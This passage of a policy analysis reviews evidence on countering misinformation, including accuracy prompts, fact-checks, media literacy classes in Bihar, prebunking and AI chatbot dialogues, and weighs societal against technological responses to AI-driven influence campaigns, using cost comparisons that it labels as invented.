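The 16-country headline experiment also tested two inexpensive ways to improve what people share on social media. One group rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19, which brought accuracy to mind before the main task. Another group read four short tips for spotting false news, taken from a set that Facebook had used. Arechar and colleagues then asked both groups how likely they would be to share each COVID-19 headline, and compared their answers with those of people who had done neither.

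The prompt to think about accuracy and the tips both widened the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones, and the prompt's effect was about twice as large. But the prompt helped less in countries that were poorer, more corrupt and less politically open. This is likely because it only reminds people to use judgment they already have, so it helps most where people can recognize a false headline but would share it anyway, and does little where they believe the headline. Across the 16 countries, the prompt's effect tended to be larger where this mismatch between judgment and sharing was larger, with a correlation of .76.

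The effect of the tips did not differ significantly between countries. The tips may work equally well everywhere, but their effect was small, so any differences would be hard to detect. Neither method worked reliably better or worse depending on the traits tested, which included trust in the people one meets in daily life but not trust in institutions.

The experiment measured what people said they would share a few minutes later. Better sharing means a false story reaches fewer people, but the experiment doesn't show whether either method changed what people believed or how long the improvement lasted.

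### Fact-checks

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The effects varied little between countries. South Africa is far more unequal than the United Kingdom, so the similar effects are evidence against the idea that corrections fail in unequal societies, though four countries are too few to rule out a moderate difference between more and less equal ones.

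Correcting a belief may not change what people do. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes experiments from mid-2021 that prioritized places where many people already doubted vaccines. A review, *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reports that corrections made the 10,600 participants' beliefs more accurate by an average of 0.16 points, but did not detectably change their attitudes toward vaccines or intentions to get vaccinated. Someone can accept that a particular rumor is false and still refuse the vaccine because they distrust the ministry that offers it.

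The effects of fact-checks also fade. Coppock et al. (2023) tested 21 widely shared false claims, and fact-checks of them, during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The false claims raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. About 66% of the fact-checks' effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. The remaining 50%, about 5.3 points, is still more than the false claims added, so one fact-check can outweigh one exposure for at least a couple of weeks. Countering a campaign that repeats its claim for months would take repeated corrections.

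In all these experiments, researchers showed people the fact-check. Outside a survey, someone who distrusts fact-checkers may never open a fact-check. These results show that corrections can persuade people in unequal countries who read them, but the experiments don't measure any harm distrust does by keeping people from reading corrections.

### Lessons in judging news

Media literacy training teaches people to judge information for themselves, so in principle it could help those who trust no official source. Early results in poorer places were discouraging. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested a short list of tips in the United States and India. Among Indians recruited online, the tips improved the ability to tell true news from false by about 0.11 standard deviations, but they had no effect in a largely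 rural sample where interviewers presented them face to face.

The political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan tested a more intensive approach, an hour-long, in-person media literacy lesson, with 1,224 people around India's 2019 election. The lesson had no overall effect, and it backfired among supporters of the governing party, according to PoliSciData's *Media Literacy Training Backfires for Ruling-Party Supporters in India*.

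Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, suspected that such lessons were too short. They worked with a state government agency in Bihar, where a third of people live below the poverty line, on a trial covering 583 villages and 13,592 students aged 13 to 18. In about half the villages, students took four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so both groups spent similar time with a teacher and classmates.

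In the weeks after the last class, the students who had learned about misinformation were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true health claims from false ones. This average includes those who skipped classes, and only about half of students attended all four. Six of the eight claims had not come up in class, so the students had not simply memorized the answers. Four months later, in a follow-up with 2,059 students, the gain was still 0.26 standard deviations. The students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories, a subject the classes had avoided.

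The students' parents also improved, by 0.27 standard deviations. Surprisingly, they gained as much as their children despite never attending. Homework and handouts may have started conversations at home. The follow-up was by telephone with a student and a parent from each household, so some may also have heard each other's answers.

Changing behavior was harder. Treated students were no more willing overall to take on a community role correcting rumors, or to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine. Boys became more willing to do these things, but girls did not, perhaps because local norms discourage girls from confronting people in public.

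The full program cost about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate that, excluding startup costs, it would cost less than $1 if existing public school teachers taught it. But they hired outside teachers because Bihar's public schools struggle with absenteeism, so the trial did not test the cheaper version. The teachers for the two sets of classes also came from separate pools, so better teaching may account for some of the gain.

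The Bihar program is a good test of whether the lessons work among poor people but a weak test for distrustful people. Before the program, 90% of the students trusted newspapers and 84% trusted television, and they tended to believe nearly everything, true or false. Their families also seem to have trusted the agency. More than 95% of parents said they would enroll their children again, and over a quarter of those cited trust in the agency as a reason. Where people distrust the government, parents might see a state course on false news as propaganda.

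Schoenberger, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reports that the team plans a follow-on study in Brazilian public schools. Brazil would be a more demanding test because it has high inequality and very low trust in government. Schoenberger also writes that some of the politicians who would have to approve the lessons benefit from misinformation.

Short courses can achieve more for the time they take than longer ones. Amar and colleagues mention a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire that improved discernment by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations. That is less than half the immediate gain from the Bihar course, but the video took a tiny fraction of the time.

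### Warnings in advance

Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they come across it. Researchers also call it inoculation, because a weak dose of the falsehood is supposed to build resistance. The evidence from outside rich Western countries is not encouraging so far. Amar and colleagues cite a study in which inoculation had no effect when researchers adapted it for people offline. In Singapore, which is rich and has high trust in government, an online inoculation game produced no significant improvement. Only 122 people completed that trial, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

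Prebunking may have an advantage where trust is low. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to limit the impact of misinformation, reports that the trustworthiness of the source does not affect how well prebunking works. One possible reason is that people can check a described trick for themselves. Someone who learns that fake accounts often start posting in the same month can look at the dates without trusting whoever pointed this out. If the finding holds in distrustful countries, an unpopular ministry could deliver such a warning about as well as a popular doctor. This is probably not true of a label that says only that a story is false.

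### Conversations with an AI

The largest effects come from AI chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

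This study comes closest to testing whether distrust of institutions changes how an AI persuades. When the researchers considered many traits together, only trust in AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference, and people with more of either changed their minds more. Only the second experiment measured institutional trust, which was the most important trait in a causal forest analysis. Still, the conversations reduced belief in every group, by an estimated 7 points or so in the least responsive and about 21 in the most responsive.

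Distrust therefore seems to make AI less persuasive when it argues for the accurate view. These experiments can't show whether distrust weakens false arguments as much.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) later tested why the conversations succeed by changing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. Telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, and halving the length of the replies each made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning. A single message that answered the person's own evidence had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

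The same paper pooled three experiments to test the role of trust in AI. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect. Even people one standard deviation below the average in trust changed their belief by 10.7 points. People who are skeptical of AI will apparently still respond to good evidence from it, at least in a paid study.

Speed matters during a manipulation campaign, because false stories often follow a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories surrounding the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In each case, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, while a fixed list of information lowered it by only about 1 point. Tailoring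 seems to matter a great deal in these experiments, unlike in those on political persuasion, probably because the AI responded to a person's reasons, whereas the political experiments mostly gave it facts about who the person was.

Most of this research is American, but *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. A conversation with a chatbot lowered belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory by about 8 points compared with the control group. The reduction was about 14 points when participants thought they were talking to a person.

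The measured advantage of the human label may be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their partner wasn't human, and those who remained may have been easier to convince. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the label made no meaningful difference for conspiracy theories in general. A health agency couldn't honestly use the advantage anyway, since passing a chatbot off as a person is deceptive. But a doctor could use AI to prepare answers to a patient's specific worries. That might combine the AI's command of the evidence with a source the patient already trusts, though neither study tested it.

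These results only partly apply to places where trust is low. The most distrustful people are probably missing from the samples, as in the political persuasion experiments, and Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used a chatbot before.

The table compares the methods. The effects use different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Effect | How long it lasted | Tested in poor, unequal or distrustful places | Does low trust weaken it? |
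|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt, one headline | Better choices about sharing | Measured only at once | Yes, in several of 16 countries | Unknown for institutional trust; weaker in more corrupt countries |
| Short tips | Smaller improvement in sharing; 0.11 standard deviations in discernment among Indians online | Measured only at once in the 16 countries | Yes, but no effect in rural India | Unknown; similar across the 16 countries |
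| Fact-check | 10.5 of 100 points in the United States | Half left after more than two weeks | Yes, including South Africa and Nigeria | Little difference between countries |
| One-hour lesson | None overall | No gain to last | Yes, in India | Unknown; backfired among governing-party supporters |
| Four classes, $4.84 per student | 0.32 standard deviations in discernment | 0.26 after four months | Yes, in Bihar, but students there were trusting | Unknown |
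| Prebunking | No effect in the two trials above | No gain to last | Little evidence | Apparently not, as regards trust in the source |
| AI conversation, about eight minutes | 12 to 17 of 100 points in the 2024 study | No fading after two months | Only the United States and United Kingdom | Yes, but it still works |

### When a warning makes people doubt the truth

Many remedies reduce belief in true news as well as false news. Hoes and colleagues found both effects for fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation.

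Showing people how to trace a photograph to its source may help them tell true news from false. A general warning that false news is everywhere gives no clue about which stories are false, so people mostly respond, sensibly, by doubting all news a little more.

A warning can improve discernment and still leave people with more mistaken judgments. If it lowers acceptance of false stories by 10 percentage points and of true stories by 4, discernment rises by 6 points. But someone who sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones would believe 5 fewer false stories and reject 38 more true ones.

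Losing belief in true reports matters more in a public that already doubts too much. Suppose three news outlets independently report a real danger, such as contaminated water, and a person needs to believe only one of them to act. If people accept 80% of true reports, 99.2% of them will believe at least one. A warning that cuts acceptance to 76% lowers that to 98.6%, so almost nobody misses the danger because of the warning. If people accept only 50% of true reports to begin with, 87.5% will believe at least one, and the same 4-point drop lowers that to 84.3%. The warning causes more than five times as many people to miss the danger in the doubting public. The real gap could be wider, since someone who distrusts all three outlets for the same reason would reject all three reports.

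A little extra doubt may be worth it where people believe almost everything. Amar and colleagues make this argument about Bihar, where belief in true claims dipped slightly straight after the classes. Four months later, the dip was no longer detectable, but the drop in belief in false claims remained. This pattern is consistent with students having learned a skill as well as becoming more suspicious.

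Warnings about AI can have a similar drawback. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which warning people beforehand about AI-generated misinformation lowered their trust in AI-generated information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a stronger warning that a chatbot was politically biased lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to use AI again to challenge their own opinions by 0.20. Chatbot conversations that correct conspiracy theories work better on people who trust AI, so a campaign that taught the public to distrust all chatbots would weaken these conversations as well as AI manipulation. The warning Orchinik and Rand tested seems to avoid much of this problem, since it left general trust in AI about the same.

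### Changing the institutions

Telling people to trust institutions does not seem to do much. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports that attempts to persuade people that health authorities are competent and well-meaning had little or no effect on behavior, even when they raised trust. The review also concludes that such attempts have minimal effects on beliefs, but its example is the prebunking result, which concerns the source of one message rather than a lasting rise in trust.

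Praising a clinic is a poor substitute for ending bribery there. If people distrust an institution because it has treated them badly, better treatment might change their minds where advertising does not. The review also warns that someone could misuse the trust that trust-building campaigns create, for example by invoking scientists in a false message.

None of the trials described above tested the effects of reducing corruption, improving public services, funding a broadcaster or redistributing income. Experiments cover only some of the steps between these reforms and false beliefs. Swedes who read about corrupt officials trusted strangers less, which suggests that cutting corruption could raise trust, but this doesn't show whether it would reduce false beliefs. The Bimboola experiments did test effects on conspiracy belief, but they changed inequality only in an imaginary society. The evidence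 on public broadcasting is correlational and weak, both in the 18-country comparison and in the later four-country survey.

Zhang and colleagues describe a program in rural Laos that treated health rumors as part of a wider problem of communication, access and trust in local services. This is close to what people who blame social conditions for false beliefs recommend. But most of the Southeast Asian interventions in the review could not isolate an effect on misinformation-related behavior, so they can't show how much improving services would help.

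How long reform would take depends on how trust forms. If people keep updating their trust as adults, a less corrupt government could gain trust within a few years. National trust can change within about a decade, as it did in the World Values Survey. But the survey doesn't show what caused the changes, and no one planned them to reduce false beliefs.

If people instead form their trust while growing up, reform would work very slowly. Suppose a reform raises institutional trust by half a standard deviation, a large change, but only among people who reach adulthood after it. In the pooled surveys, a rise of one standard deviation in trust is associated with a fall of 0.46 standard deviations in conspiracy belief. If that link were entirely causal, belief would fall by 0.23 standard deviations among the people affected. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, only a sixth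 of them would have come of age under the reform after ten years, so average belief would have fallen by about 0.04 standard deviations. After 30 years, it would have fallen by about 0.12.

These figures are optimistic about how much trust affects belief, since the panel studies found that changes in a person's trust did not reliably predict later changes in belief. They leave out benefits that might come sooner, such as people being more willing to read fact-checks. Institutional reform is also worthwhile in itself, because people benefit from honest courts and working clinics whatever they believe about conspiracies.

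Governments could test how reform affects belief without waiting 30 years. Many improvements to services reach some districts before others. If officials chose the order at random, as Amar and colleagues assigned villages, researchers could compare early and late districts over several years. They would need to ask about specific true and false claims as well as trust, because a survey that asked only about trust, like the Swedish experiment, would not show whether beliefs had changed.

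## Should effort go first to society or to technology?

Effort should probably go first to measures that work quickly and don't depend on public trust, such as removing networks of fake accounts and counting votes in the open. These include changes to both technology and institutions. Slower work, such as teaching people to judge news, might prevent more harm for the same money, but only if the benefits last for years, and the trials of such teaching followed people for a few months at most.

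### The case for society and the case for speed

In *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026*, written for the World Economic Forum, Singh and Jagolinzer (2026) argue for strengthening society. They say online technology has undermined three supports of democracy: verification (shared trust in what is true), deliberation (safe places for questions and debate) and accountability (holding people responsible when they unlawfully cause harm). They praise Finland, where schoolchildren learn to notice when someone is trying to manipulate them. They also want regulation and better deepfake detection, so their difference with people who would start with technology is mostly one of emphasis.

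People who would put society first often point to fragile states. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses Mali and Ethiopia to argue that automated disinformation is especially destabilizing where trust is low and people dispute the government's legitimacy. It calls for better public services and more accountable institutions, because communication alone does not create trust. The paper forecasts risks and does not measure whether a campaign does more harm in Mali than elsewhere.

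There is reason to expect less harm for now in places where fewer people use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Online campaigns reach fewer people directly in such places, although journalists, teachers and religious leaders may pass false stories on by radio and word of mouth.

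People who would start with technology point out that AI improves within months, while trust can take decades to change. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They want platforms to watch continuously for suspicious coordination, submit to public audits and earn nothing from posts that swarms spread. They trace the harm to product design, commercial incentives and governance, which a government can probably change faster than it can change a population's trust.

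But the pace of AI also weakens the case for some technical limits. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024) distinguish limits on what AI can do, or who can use it, from adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from whatever AI exists. They expect limits to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Safeguards at a few large companies do little to stop an operator who can use another organization's model.

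Bernardi and colleagues count detection tools, signed records of origin, public awareness campaigns and rerunning a manipulated election as forms of adaptation. Their argument that limits become less effective over time therefore applies more to safeguards inside models than to a platform's removal of fake accounts. Limits still give society time to adapt, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release powerful models in stages.

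### How large is the problem so far?

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, because mass persuasion is hard whoever writes the message. They cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. AI content was also scarce in 2024. In a sample of 2 million WhatsApp messages from India, fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages contained AI content.

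Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in 39 of 78 uses of AI in elections that year. They estimated that making content similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. In their view, people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so reducing demand for such stories would help more than reducing the supply. They therefore doubt that AI has changed much, but agree with the society-first camp that institutions need repair.

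Their price comparison works for a single fake image but not for a swarm. A swarm's advantage would be thousands of accounts holding conversations for months, which human staff could never have done for a few hundred dollars. In the UK conversation experiments, people who initially disagreed also changed their views more than the average participant did, so operators may be able to influence people who don't already agree with them.

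Both camps accept that some well-known past operations achieved little. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think this is partly because human operators are expensive and slow, which AI could change. Kapoor and Narayanan think the main obstacle is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that social context limits which AI content spreads, and that creators often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

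Events since 2024 have weakened the argument that AI content is rare, but they provide less evidence about whether it persuades anyone. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Still, $137 million is less than 1% of what the whole 2024 cycle cost.

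Operators have also found ways to reach an audience without building one. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI says it stopped the operation, but that doesn't tell us how many readers believed the stories.

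Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility. The sceptics are probably right about the harm so far, but the 2024 elections are weak evidence of what such teams could do in 2028.

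### Comparing two programs

A simple formula can show what the choice depends on:

value for money = people reached × effect × duration ÷ cost

Suppose a government can pay for either school lessons in judging news or a team that removes fake accounts from platforms. The lessons cost €40 million, reach 2 million students, and prevent 0.04 false beliefs per student per year for ten years. The team costs €60 million, protects 30 million people, and prevents 0.02 false beliefs per person per year, but works for only one year before operators learn to evade it. These figures are invented.

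lessons: 2,000,000 × 0.04 × 10 ÷ 40 = 20,000 false beliefs prevented per €1 million

platform team: 30,000,000 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 60 = 10,000 per €1 million

The lessons do twice as well on these figures, but changing one assumption can reverse the result.

| Assumption changed (invented figures) | Lessons, per €1 million | Platform team, per €1 million | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 | Lessons |
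| Lessons stop working after four months | About 700 | 10,000 | Platform team |
| Only the next 12 months count | 2,000 | 10,000 | Platform team |
| Operators evade the team after three months | 20,000 | 2,500 | Lessons |
| The team catches only AI-made falsehoods, a tenth of the total | 20,000 | 1,000 | Lessons |

How long the effects last is the least certain input to the ranking. The Bihar classes still improved students' judgment after four months, but nobody knows whether they will after ten years. Following those students for longer would probably do more to settle the ranking than another short trial.

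The third row contains the argument for putting technology first. Someone who expects a dangerous campaign in the next year should prefer the team, even if the lessons would do more good over a decade.

Even if the sceptics are right and campaigns are, say, half as harmful as people fear, both programs would prevent half as much harm, so their order would stay the same. A government should then spend less on both and more on something else. If the team deals only with AI content, as in the last row, the lessons' lead grows from twofold to twentyfold, because lessons also help against falsehoods that people write themselves.

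Real programs have inputs just as uncertain as these. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, reviewed ten kinds of policy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found none that was at once well studied, very effective and easy to expand. They advise governments to fund a mixture and adjust it as evidence arrives. They want slow reforms such as reviving local news to get more attention, and suspect that platforms' removal of fake accounts gets too much. Studies strongly suggest that the decline of local news has reduced civic knowledge and trust, but nobody has directly tested whether paying for its revival would restore them.

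### When one measure changes the value of another

A government that funds several measures also has to consider how they interact. Suppose campaigns would do 100 units of harm, and lessons would prevent half of whatever harm gets past the platforms. The lessons prevent 50 units if platforms do nothing, but only 10 if platforms already stop 80% of the harm, because only 20 units remain. They cost the same in both cases but prevent a fifth as much harm in the second. Economists call measures that reduce each other's value in this way substitutes.

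Complements are measures that make each other more valuable. A correction, for example, reduces harm only if people see it and believe it. If 20% of the people who heard a rumor see the correction and 30% of those believe it, it works on 6% of everyone who heard the rumor.

| What changes (invented figures) | See it | Believe it if they see it | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 6% | None |
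| Platforms show it more widely | 60% | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| The agency issuing it earns more trust | 20% | 60% | 12% | 6 points |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 36% | 30 points |

The two changes gain 30 points together but only 12 and 6 separately. If nobody believed the agency, showing its correction to everyone would achieve nothing.

A country with low trust should therefore consider how much trust each technology requires. Removing fake accounts requires little, so doing it well makes public resilience less urgent against campaigns that rely on them. Labels and official corrections work only if people believe whoever issues them, so they may be a poor choice until the issuer has earned some trust.

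Rice's *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media* cites analysts who attribute Taiwan's success to institutions acting at the right time, with a public that was already good at judging online information. That would mean institutional action and public skill reinforce each other, but a single country can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that American election officials see trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI content will undermine it. AI tools could help officials quickly produce accurate material for their own districts, but many lack access to the tools, and those with access may lack the skills or time to use them. Funding software would therefore do little for an office that has no staff to run it.

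### Where the money goes

In the European Union (EU), public money already goes mostly to society. *The Case for Supporting Democratic Resilience* (Scott, 2026) reviewed the EU's 2021–2027 budget and found about €243 million for democratic resilience in its two main programs for civil society and research, €240 million for journalism and media, and €35 million for enforcing digital rules. These figures leave out what technology companies spend on following the rules, so they understate the effort put into technology.

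The grants are also short. About 84% of the €243 million goes to projects that last 12 to 36 months and can't be renewed. From 2022 to 2025, one €5.7 million research project built AI-assisted tools for verifying content, and then its group of 14 organizations dissolved. Slow programs are worth funding mainly because their benefits could last, and grants like these make that less likely. Scott recommends grants of five to seven years that the EU could renew once.

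The next budget, for 2028–2034, may repeat the problem on a larger scale. Its AgoraEU program would receive €8.6 billion, or 0.43% of the proposed budget, for culture, media, and citizens' rights and participation. EU DisinfoLab (2026) complains that the proposal still addresses disinformation mainly by funding journalists and media literacy. Other civil society groups fit only under broader headings such as resilience.

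The European Commission has also published a plan, the European Democracy Shield, that makes "societal resilience" one of three priorities. Quaritsch (2025) counts roughly 50 actions in it and finds that most commit the Commission to voluntary coordination, non-binding guidance or strengthening existing law, with little detail about how or when.

### Inequality, blame and bad governments

Helping poorer people live better is a good reason to reduce inequality, whatever the effect on manipulation, but it doesn't show that inequality should come first in a plan against AI manipulation. Suppose a housing program produces 95 units of benefit by housing people and 5 by making them harder to manipulate. A platform team that costs the same produces 20 units, all by reducing manipulation. A finance ministry should choose the housing program, but it would do so even without the argument about AI.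 An agency whose only job is to reduce manipulation would achieve four times as much by funding the platform team.

Putting society first can also excuse the companies that build and distribute AI, because a developer can blame a country's distrust and present its own product as incidental. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that technology companies may refuse to make meaningful changes because they put expansion ahead of safety. Xinhua reports that AI companies spent millions lobbying against unfavorable laws before the midterms.

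However, the party that caused a harm may not be the one that can reduce it most cheaply. A factory that pollutes a river can pay for the town's water filters, and a government could similarly tax platforms to pay for lessons or local news. OpenAI already funds some work of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists AI resilience among the areas that will share at least $1 billion over a year.

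Such grants can't replace safeguards that only a developer can build. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, simply telling a model to use only accurate information cut its ability to promote false theories by more than half, though this safeguard depends on companies being willing to adopt it.

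Raising trust in a government that lies would make it easier for that government to manipulate people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that Ethiopia's government can organize online influence itself, and that Uganda's government blocked social media during the 2021 election after platforms removed accounts linked to it. Technical measures can also help such governments. Requiring proof of identity would make fake accounts harder to run, but some opponents of Egypt's government have protected themselves by using accounts without personal information. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore want platforms to let people prove they are real but still post under a pseudonym.

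In such a country, the aim should be institutions that deserve trust, and some of these can be outside the government. Radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024–2025, so independent local stations and fact-checkers who work in local languages could reach many people whom an online label would miss. Outside funders could support them without strengthening the state's control over information, if the state let them operate.

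### Damage that lasts

Manipulation could also damage a society's ability to reach sound judgments together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry that AI swarms would create a false impression of agreement, and that people would then copy one another instead of judging for themselves. When people judge independently, their errors tend to cancel out. If 100 people each estimate a number with a typical error of 10, their average will typically be off by about 1. But if a swarm pushes every estimate 5 too high, the average will be off by about 5, however many people take part.

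Some damage could also outlast the campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers. Its main audience seems to be programs that collect text for training AI, so false stories could reappear in future chatbots' answers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest more generally that some AI risks could cause permanent harm if society fails to respond in time.

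Counting lasting damage can change which of the two invented programs ranks first. Suppose there is a 2% chance that campaigns in the coming year will impair public judgment for 30 years, adding 0.1 false beliefs per person per year among 30 million people, or 90 million in total. If the platform team halves that chance to 1%, it prevents another 900,000 false beliefs on average. This raises its score from 10,000 to 25,000 false beliefs prevented per €1 million, above the lessons' 20,000.

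The lessons would be the better choice again if they reduced the chance by even a quarter of a percentage point. But they can't do this if most students finish them after the dangerous year. Long-term stakes are therefore a reason to prioritize measures that take effect before the damage becomes permanent, usually the faster ones.

All of this depends on a 2% chance that nobody knows how to estimate. Simon and Altay argue that catastrophic effects in 2024 would have left clear traces, though they accept that their evidence doesn't rule out subtler ones. Slow damage would be hard to see in election results, which also makes the warning hard to disprove. Even a tiny probability of a vast harm could justify almost any program. Regular surveys could provide better evidence by measuring whether supporters of rival parties still agree on easily checked facts, such as who won the last election,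 and whether they change their minds after seeing a correction.

Damage is most likely to be permanent if a society loses its means of finding and correcting mistakes, including fair elections, independent courts, honest statistics and a free press. Protecting these may be urgent even where trust is low, and some of the work is quick. Before the next election, a government could open vote counts to observers from rival parties, as Taiwan does. But slower programs should start before the quick ones are finished. If it takes 20 years to build institutions that people have good reason to trust, a country that starts in 2036 won't have them until 2056.
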